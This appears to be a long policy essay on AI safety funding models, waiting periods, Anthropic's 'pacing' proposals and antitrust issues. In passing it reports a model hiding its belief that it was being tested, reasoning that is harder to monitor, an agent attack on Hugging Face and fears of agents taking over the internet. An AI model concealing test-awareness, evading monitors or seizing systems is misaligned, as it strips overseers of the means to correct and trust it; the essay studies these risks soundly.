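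OpenAI and Anthropic support compulsory testing, but they have a commercial interest in its details. Khan observes that OpenAI's blueprint concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, where regulation imposes regular costs on companies with many customers. CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it evaluates, which could let them influence what counts as dangerous. Anthropic plans to back its own proposal with substantial funding. It already does much of what the proposal would require, so the rules would cost it relatively little. But some of the terms it proposes could hurt it, including penalties that rise with worldwide revenue and no immunity from lawsuits for companies that follow the rules.

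Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January 2027, which may help the stronger bills. Most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican sponsor. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

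## How much to spend on safety research, when, and on what

A government that can block dangerous models still has to identify them, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model. Safety researchers are trying to develop one, along with ways to make models behave as intended and to limit the damage when they don't. Companies, governments and charities fund this work, and they have to decide how much to spend without knowing when AGI will arrive.

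### Why companies may spend too little

A company that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a monitoring method costs $100 million to develop and would prevent $1 billion of expected damage. Only $50 million of that damage would fall on the company, through lost customers and lawsuits. The company would therefore lose $50 million by developing the method, although society would gain $900 million.

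Rivals can also use whatever a company publishes. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into English. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, released the training code for anyone to use.

Countries have the same problem. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if British research makes AI safer everywhere, more than 99% of the people it protects live abroad.

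The counterargument is that customers already pay for much of this work. A business won't give an AI agent its passwords if the agent might leak them or delete files, so a developer with more reliable models sells more. This is a good argument about failures that customers see often, but a weaker one about harm to outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and about disasters that no customer has yet experienced. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its value or a hundred times.

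Some safety research also speeds up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on which behaviour people prefer, partly because human goals are hard to write down as rules. The method later helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use, and ChatGPT's success drew far more money into AI. Public funders can reduce this problem by choosing projects that companies have little reason to pay for, such as checking other developers' safety claims or studying harm to people who aren't customers.

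### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the method governments use for road safety to AI. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones uses this calculation as the starting point for a model of how much a country should spend.

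The argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also think that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They consider such analysis a better guide for democratic governments than arguments about the distant future, which can justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

In Jones's model, people spend a share x of GDP on safety each year for T years. At the end of that time AI either kills everyone or the danger passes. The chance that it kills everyone is

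δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × x)]

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk in ten years' time. Money can remove half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half.

The benefit depends on W, the amount people would pay to remove all the removable risk. Jones assumes that an average person has 40 years left now and will have 30 when the danger arrives, so he lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is about 120 times a year's income. The removable risk is 0.5%, so W is 0.5% of that amount, or 0.6 years' income.

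In Jones's model, spending nothing is best if ξ × T × W is less than about 1. His baseline value is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so he concludes that people should spend, and he puts the best budget at 15.8% of GDP a year.

**Jones's results when one assumption changes**

| Assumption | Best yearly budget, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
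| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value a future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and during which the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP. He doubts, however, that 4% was the right amount.

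These budgets are too high by Jones's own value of life. At the baseline, each person gives up 15.8% of income for ten years, or about $134,000. In return, the risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The budgets are too high because the formula includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

When all ten years of cost are included, the condition no longer depends on T, and spending nothing is best if ξ × W is less than about 1. At the baseline, ξ × W is 0.3, so the best budget is zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are probably too high as well.

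Large budgets can still be worthwhile if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The best budget is about 8% of GDP a year with a 5% risk and the full cost included, and about 5% with a 1% risk and the future generation in the table.

### The assumption that matters most

Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk, and Jones's results are very sensitive to the size of this effect. In his original formula, the best budget is 7.2% of GDP if spending a full year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, but zero if it would remove 15%.

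How quickly the returns to spending diminish also matters. Jones assumes that the first dollars spent are only slightly more effective than later ones. In his baseline, the first $10 billion of American spending would remove just 0.024% of the removable risk. A young field that still lacks basic tests could probably achieve much more with its first $10 billion than with its hundredth.

Jones also makes a rougher calculation with a different curve, in which each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. This gives a budget of 1.8% of GDP a year. If the same benefit takes ten years of spending, the budget falls to about 0.2% of GDP a year, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States.

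A smaller spending decision is easier to check. Suppose the US government is considering an extra $10 billion for safety research. If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of death for 340 million people by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion. The research is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that means reducing it by 1/3,400.

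Suppose the research has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a method that removes 5% of the risk. The expected benefit is $17 billion, so the research is worth its cost. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is only $1.7 billion, less than the research costs. No existing data can show which guess is closer, so there is good reason to fund a varied set of projects and check what they achieve before increasing the budget.

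Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would raise more money as AI grew, but it would fall equally on dangerous and harmless uses. Governments would also still have to work out how much is worth spending on the research.

### Cook and Corlouer's model of when to spend

A funder can spend money now or invest it and spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for philanthropists. Each year, the funder spends part of an invested fund on research or on gaining influence over AI developers. Research and influence build up over time, though some earlier work becomes outdated.

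As this work accumulates, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve. Early work raises it only a little, later work raises it much more, and eventually further work adds little. For each year, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives that year by the chance that it goes well if it does, then adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

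Cook and Corlouer defined three levels of how difficult safety is by the chance that AGI would have gone well if it had arrived in 2022. They set the chance at 25% for easy, 10% for medium and 4% for hard.

**Best share of the fund to spend each year, 2022–2030 (approximate)**

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
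| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At the time of the study, the philanthropists in it spent at most 3% a year. Assuming medium difficulty and AGI expected in 2040, the best spending schedule raised the chance of success by about 15% compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

In this model, the funder spends faster when AGI is closer, because money left over when AGI arrives does little good. The effect is strongest when safety is hard. In that case, the funder has to spend at once if AGI is close, but if AGI is decades away, it is better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

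These dates are relative to 2022, when 2030 was eight years away. Someone who now expects AGI in 2033 or 2034 is in much the same position, so the first column applies to them. For someone who expects it in 2050, the answer lies between the other two columns.

Diminishing returns are a reason not to spend everything at once. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research that year. On that assumption, spending $10 million a year for ten years produces about five times as much research as spending $100 million in a single year. If returns diminish more slowly, the best spending rate is higher.

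The model counts research as finished in the year the funder pays for it. If a project actually takes five years, money spent in the last five years before AGI arrives is too late, so the funder should plan as if AGI were coming five years sooner. With a median of 2040, that means spending at a rate between those in the first two columns.

Cook and Corlouer tested two changes to the standard case. In one, research becomes cheaper as it accumulates, because more people can work in parallel. In the other, it becomes more expensive, because only a few people can solve the problems that remain. Both changes raised the best spending rate. The second result surprised them, and they left the explanation for later work.

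### How far to trust the spending rates

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When he allowed for uncertainty in most of them, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year. The best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The case for spending more than 3% is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 35%.

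Other modelling choices also change the answer a great deal. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model in which funders should spend about 3% a year if the median date for AGI is within a few decades, and nothing yet if AGI is very unlikely this decade. In a second model by Cook and Corlouer, the greatest effort should come after the most likely year for AGI, because the model assumes the funder's resources will still be growing quickly. A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this result "super counterintuitive" and asked whether it was a reason to reject the model.

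Saving is also riskier than the main model implies. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the fund was growing by 20% a year, based partly on the wealth of donors in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after they published.

Cook and Corlouer think their biggest omission is research that other people fund. If universities and companies are going to solve a problem anyway, the timing of a philanthropist's spending hardly matters. Unlike philanthropists, governments can borrow, so they have less need to save in advance. Their main reason to increase a research budget gradually is that the field cannot absorb a sudden increase.

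### Who pays for safety research now

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI safety research. Britain has some of the largest public programmes. In October 2026 the government announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute (AISI), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for testing as well as research. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers with money from several governments, companies and charities.

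Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification, the practice of proving that software meets a specification.

**Some announced funding for AI safety**

| Funder or programme | Amount | Date |
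|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | October 2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27 million | February 2026 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years | 2024 |
| US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2024 |
| US National Science Foundation, with the charity Open Philanthropy | $20 million | 2023 |
| EU AI Office, for outside technical help | About €9 million | 2025 |
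| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy, for technical research | $40 million | 2025 |
| Donors to METR | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 |

These amounts add up to about $460 million. The total is rough, because it mixes one-year and multi-year budgets, includes testing and leaves out many grants. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be the largest amount. The leading developers don't publish comparable figures, and much of the work would be hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

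In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent $460 million on computing power and infrastructure about every four days. Some of that computing power serves customers or supports safety research, so this is not a clean comparison of safety and capability spending. Even if actual spending on safety research were several times the estimated total, it would still be small compared with one developer's computing bill.

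The total also depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announces up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments for a British laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Including it would nearly double the total. The laboratory could limit the harm from a misused model, but it won't produce methods for keeping a model under control.

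### The call for one third of research budgets

Writing in *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

No leading developer or government has publicly adopted that target. OpenAI made the best-known company promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team that would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the month the *Science* article appeared, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

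Governments have since set up safety institutes, but with fixed budgets rather than a share of AI research spending. A share would grow with the industry. But the proposal did not estimate how much the money would reduce risk, and a company could reach a third by relabelling product work as safety research. A promise of computing power for named projects, with an outsider checking that the researchers receive it, would be harder to evade.

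### What limits the use of more money

More money can't immediately produce more trained researchers, so a sudden increase in funding mostly raises pay or moves people between projects. On Cook and Corlouer's assumption about diminishing returns, five times as much money in one year would produce only about 62% more research. They also report that funders had too few staff to assess applications and too few projects that could use large sums well. Small early grants help with both problems by showing which teams deserve more.

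Other research needs computing power and access to a model's weights. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation method trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from those words. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description has probably captured something real.

An outsider therefore needs a frontier model's weights, and enough computing power to train two more copies of it, to apply this method. A larger grant won't get a researcher the weights of a closed model, because developers don't share them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for popular open models, which anyone can study, but problems that appear only in the most capable models may not show up in these open ones.

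Developers can also give outside researchers secure access inside the company, as METR's team at Anthropic already has to some extent. This costs far less than training a rival model. But the developer decides who gets access and what they can publish, so outsiders who study sensitive failures may need a legal right of access more than another grant.

### How timelines change the choice of projects

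A project that takes eight years is useless if AGI arrives in five and nobody can use unfinished results. Like the earlier timing example, the table makes the simple assumption that the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant.

**Chance of finishing a project before AGI arrives (illustrative)**

| Median arrival of AGI | 18-month project | 8-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years from now | 59% | 6% |
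| 7 years from now | 86% | 45% |
| 24 years from now | 96% | 79% |

With a median of two years, the eight-year project has to be almost ten times as valuable as the short one to be the better choice. With a median of seven years, it has to be about twice as valuable, so some slow research is still worth funding.

Google DeepMind faces this trade-off in its own work. Shah and colleagues note that some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, while others are rougher but available sooner. The researchers work mostly on methods that will be ready soon.

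*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, has moved in the same direction. Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on explaining completely how neural networks work by breaking them into parts that people can understand. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

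One reason is that testers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to explain past incidents, such as the attacks on real systems during tests, and this often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

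The choice also reflects what has worked. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks feasible. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this kind of translation to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now uses similar tools to monitor models in use, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

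The shift is weak evidence that AGI is near. Lindsey's reasons would apply even if AGI were 20 years away, because current models already cause the problems the team wants to solve. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, with experiments to measure progress.

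If both companies concentrate on quick results, slower research depends more on public funders and charities. ARIA's work on mathematical guarantees, for example, might come too late if AGI arrives in 2028 but be very valuable if it arrives in 2040. A large funder can support both quick and slow research, while a small team usually has to choose a deadline and work towards it.

### Leaving research to later AI systems

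AI systems may soon do much of the safety research themselves, and more cheaply than people. If so, a funder who waits could get more for the same money. Suppose that in three years, AI will triple the amount of research a dollar buys. If the median date for AGI is seven years away, there is a 74% chance that AGI will not arrive within those three years, so waiting produces about 2.2 times as much useful research on average as spending now. If the median is two years away, the chance is only 35% and waiting gains almost nothing.

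This probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because AI that triples safety researchers' output would also speed up other AI research and bring AGI closer. But AI can already do useful safety work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, using an automated system that it compared with outsiders' attempts on its biological weapons safeguards.

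The search for jailbreaks suits automation because a tester can quickly see whether one has worked. An argument that a future model will stay honest when nobody is watching is much harder to check. An AI system might make a subtle mistake in such an argument, or might mislead its users about a method meant to control it. Researchers need reliable ways to check this work before they hand it over to AI systems, and they can't rely entirely on those systems to develop the checks.

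Some tasks can't wait for better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes problems that a trustworthy superintelligence could solve from those that arise before it exists. It also predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer simulation more than it speeds up slow physical experiments, and that people and institutions will change much more slowly. A government could leave part of a mathematical proof to later AI systems, but it needs to train the officials who will judge the result before those systems arrive.

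Funders who wait also need a way to spend the money quickly. Cook and Corlouer considered a warning period of about six months before AGI, and assumed that ten times as much money would then buy only about 12% more research, because few people would have the necessary knowledge and access. AI systems that can do research could make last-minute money much more useful, since a funder can rent computing power faster than it can train people. But every AI company will want the same chips at that time. A funder that plans to wait should arrange computing power and access to capable models in advance, and pay now for the people and methods needed to check what those models produce.

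## Slowing development to gain time

Testing, safety research and lawmaking all need time that money can't fully replace, so some researchers and company heads want to slow AI development. The table shows the chance that a safeguard taking 18 months to build will be ready before AGI. It assumes the same constant yearly chance of AGI arriving as the earlier examples, and that slowing development delays every possible arrival date by the same amount.

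**Chance that an 18-month safeguard is ready before AGI (illustrative)**

| Median arrival of AGI | No delay | Four-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years from now | 59% | 67% | 84% |
| 7 years from now | 86% | 89% | 95% |
| 20 years from now | 95% | 96% | 98% |

A delay helps most if AGI is near. If AGI is 20 years away, slowing down for a year now postpones AI's benefits and barely improves the odds of a good outcome. A government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive may therefore prefer a rule that takes effect only when AI begins to speed up its own development.

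The percentages also depend on somebody building the safeguard in the extra time and on rivals slowing down too. If only the leading company stops and its nearest rival is three months behind, frontier development is delayed by about three months.

### Four ways to slow down

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new model to help build its successors | Safety testing, and research with older models | After a fixed number of days |
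| Limit on AI-assisted research | Research that exceeds a cap on computing power or lacks human oversight | Research within the limit | When the regulator changes the limit |
| Conditional halt | Training or using models above a danger level | Work below that level | When the developer has the required safeguard |
| General pause | All work on more capable models | Use of existing models, and safety research | On a set date or by a new decision |

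A conditional halt adapts best to evidence, but someone has to judge whether the safeguard is good enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects such judgements to stay contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than safety.

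### From an open letter to a plan

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. The same week, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

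The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day.

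The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI's progress. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that unless these tools are prepared in advance, companies and governments may be unable to coordinate later, or may have to use much worse methods. This is the same reasoning as radical optionality, and it holds whether timelines are long or short.

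On September 12 Amodei called for an actual slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that a group of agents with similar aims and greater skill might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

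Dario Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, agreeing on common limits among developers in democracies, then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

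*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlined a federal law. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, submit it to outside testing, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, and models could not pass certain capability levels without matching gains in safety. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the period, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei aims to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

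Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days, which it calls an experiment. Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is evidence that Anthropic is using the time, though the total doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones.

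### What a wait of 60 to 90 days could achieve

Even a 14-day wait is long enough to run a test like AISI's four-day one and repeat it if something goes wrong. A study like METR's eleven-week one at Anthropic would fit into 90 days but not 60. Building a new test can take longer than any of these waits, so testers would have to start building tests for new dangers before the model was finished. A bad result also has to have consequences, because otherwise the company can start using a dangerous model as soon as the wait ends.

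The wait slows progress by less than its own length, because the company's research continues with the previous model. If research runs at speed a with the old model and speed b with the new one, a wait of w days sets the company back by

w × (1 − a / b)

days. If a new model would raise the share of research that AI does from 26% to 50%, Amdahl's law gives speeds of 1.35 and 2, so waiting 60 days to use it costs about 19 days of progress.

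This loss recurs with every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total delay to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive work, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement adds little confidence.

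Postponing pretraining gains even less time. Lifland's median estimate is that a six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is a substantial commercial sacrifice.

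These delays are all much shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because each day already produces less delay in a 60-day wait than in a 14-day one. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to assist with AI research.

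If the rule covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities" than the one before, a company could advance in many small steps and never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains add up. The clock would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The wait would begin at ten days and could rise to 90, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

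### The case for stopping

Some critics think slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates that waiting 14 days per model generation would delay a loss of control by 84 days, if control is lost after six more generations and no progress happens during the waits. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. Supporters of this view call it "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness is the important part because, with rivals a few months behind, one company's stop gains little time unless it persuades other companies or governments to follow.

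The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, as the law does with new medicines. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, a company may proceed unless the government finds the risk unacceptable.

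A prohibition on superintelligence would be narrower than a general pause because it would leave existing and specialised AI alone. But the statement doesn't explain who would decide that scientists agree, or how anyone could tell beforehand that a training run would produce superintelligence. Regulators would have to stop companies well before they reached superintelligence, using a proxy such as training compute, which becomes less reliable as methods improve.

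Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about an international deal. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

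They disagree mainly about how long the safety problem will take to solve. Lifland thinks it needs many years of slower development, even with AI doing some of the research. If he is right, a wait of 60 to 90 days is too short. If one more year would be enough, a longer waiting period might work without stopping all development.

### The case against slowing down

Slowing development would also delay treatments that could save lives. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a four-month delay would lead to about two million more deaths. That is roughly 0.025% of the world's population, so on this measure the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.025 percentage points. A ten-year prohibition would have to lower it by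 more than 0.7 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may find that plausible, but someone who puts it at 0.5% could not justify the prohibition this way, because it could lower the risk by at most 0.5 points.

Another objection is that China would catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. A four-month delay would use up a third to two-thirds of that if Chinese developers kept their pace. Amodei would combine pacing with tighter export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This is a good reply for a delay of a few months, but not for one of several years, which is why Lifland wants a deal with China.

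A long pause could also make later progress more sudden. If companies stopped large training runs but kept buying chips and improving their methods, they would build up an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power and ideas. If the compute available for training kept growing 4.3-fold a year, the first new model after a two-year pause could use about 18 times as much as the last one, and nobody would have studied models of intermediate size. Regulators could limit this jump by letting training runs grow only in steps after the pause, and investors might buy fewer chips if they expected a pause. A waiting period that restricts only a model's use creates less of an overhang, which is one reason annawang would let training continue.

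In September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the largest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition (Axios, December 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Carney (2026, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*) goes further and argues that the companies don't need to capture the rules because they are writing them.

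There are some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. But the proposed law would spare most start-ups, because it would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter rules and opposes shielding companies that comply from lawsuits. Both positions could cost Anthropic money. Khan's worry about thresholds suggests that the best test of the charge is how a bill treats the next company to approach the frontier.

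Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked why companies need Washington's permission to slow down. Each company is free to slow down alone, but it may lose customers to those that don't. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break the law.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition unreasonably. An agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers much as an agreement to raise prices does. Good intentions are a weak defence: in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

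On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They say the companies largely made the agreement on September 12, when the other leaders endorsed Amodei's essay. They cite the July letter, which mentions "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone, as earlier evidence.

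The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This may help the defendants, since both the July letter and Amodei's essay asked for government support. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed with one another, which public praise for a rival's proposal does not prove. A private agreement on release dates or the size of training runs would be much riskier for the companies.

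Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give rivals cover to discuss prices and product plans as well as safety. But guidance only shows companies what the government is likely to challenge, and would not stop customers from suing, as they did in September.

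Congress could avoid most of this dispute by imposing the waiting period itself. Companies then wouldn't need an agreement with one another, and developers that never supported the slowdown would have to wait too.

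## Why countries race and what an enforceable agreement would need

An American waiting period would not bind Chinese developers, and a government that slows its own companies may fear that a rival will use the time to get ahead. An agreement between countries could reduce that fear, but only if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it and can check that the other is keeping it.

### When racing pays and when restraint pays

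The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice as a simple game between two countries. Each decides whether to hold back or to race, and racing means moving resources away from reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a benefit B from using it later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that holds back while its rival races has a lower chance, x, of coming first. If either country races, both lose c because the AGI is more dangerous.

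Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. The tables give each country's average payoff, with Country 1's first.

**Low danger (c = 1): each country does better by racing, whatever the other does**

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

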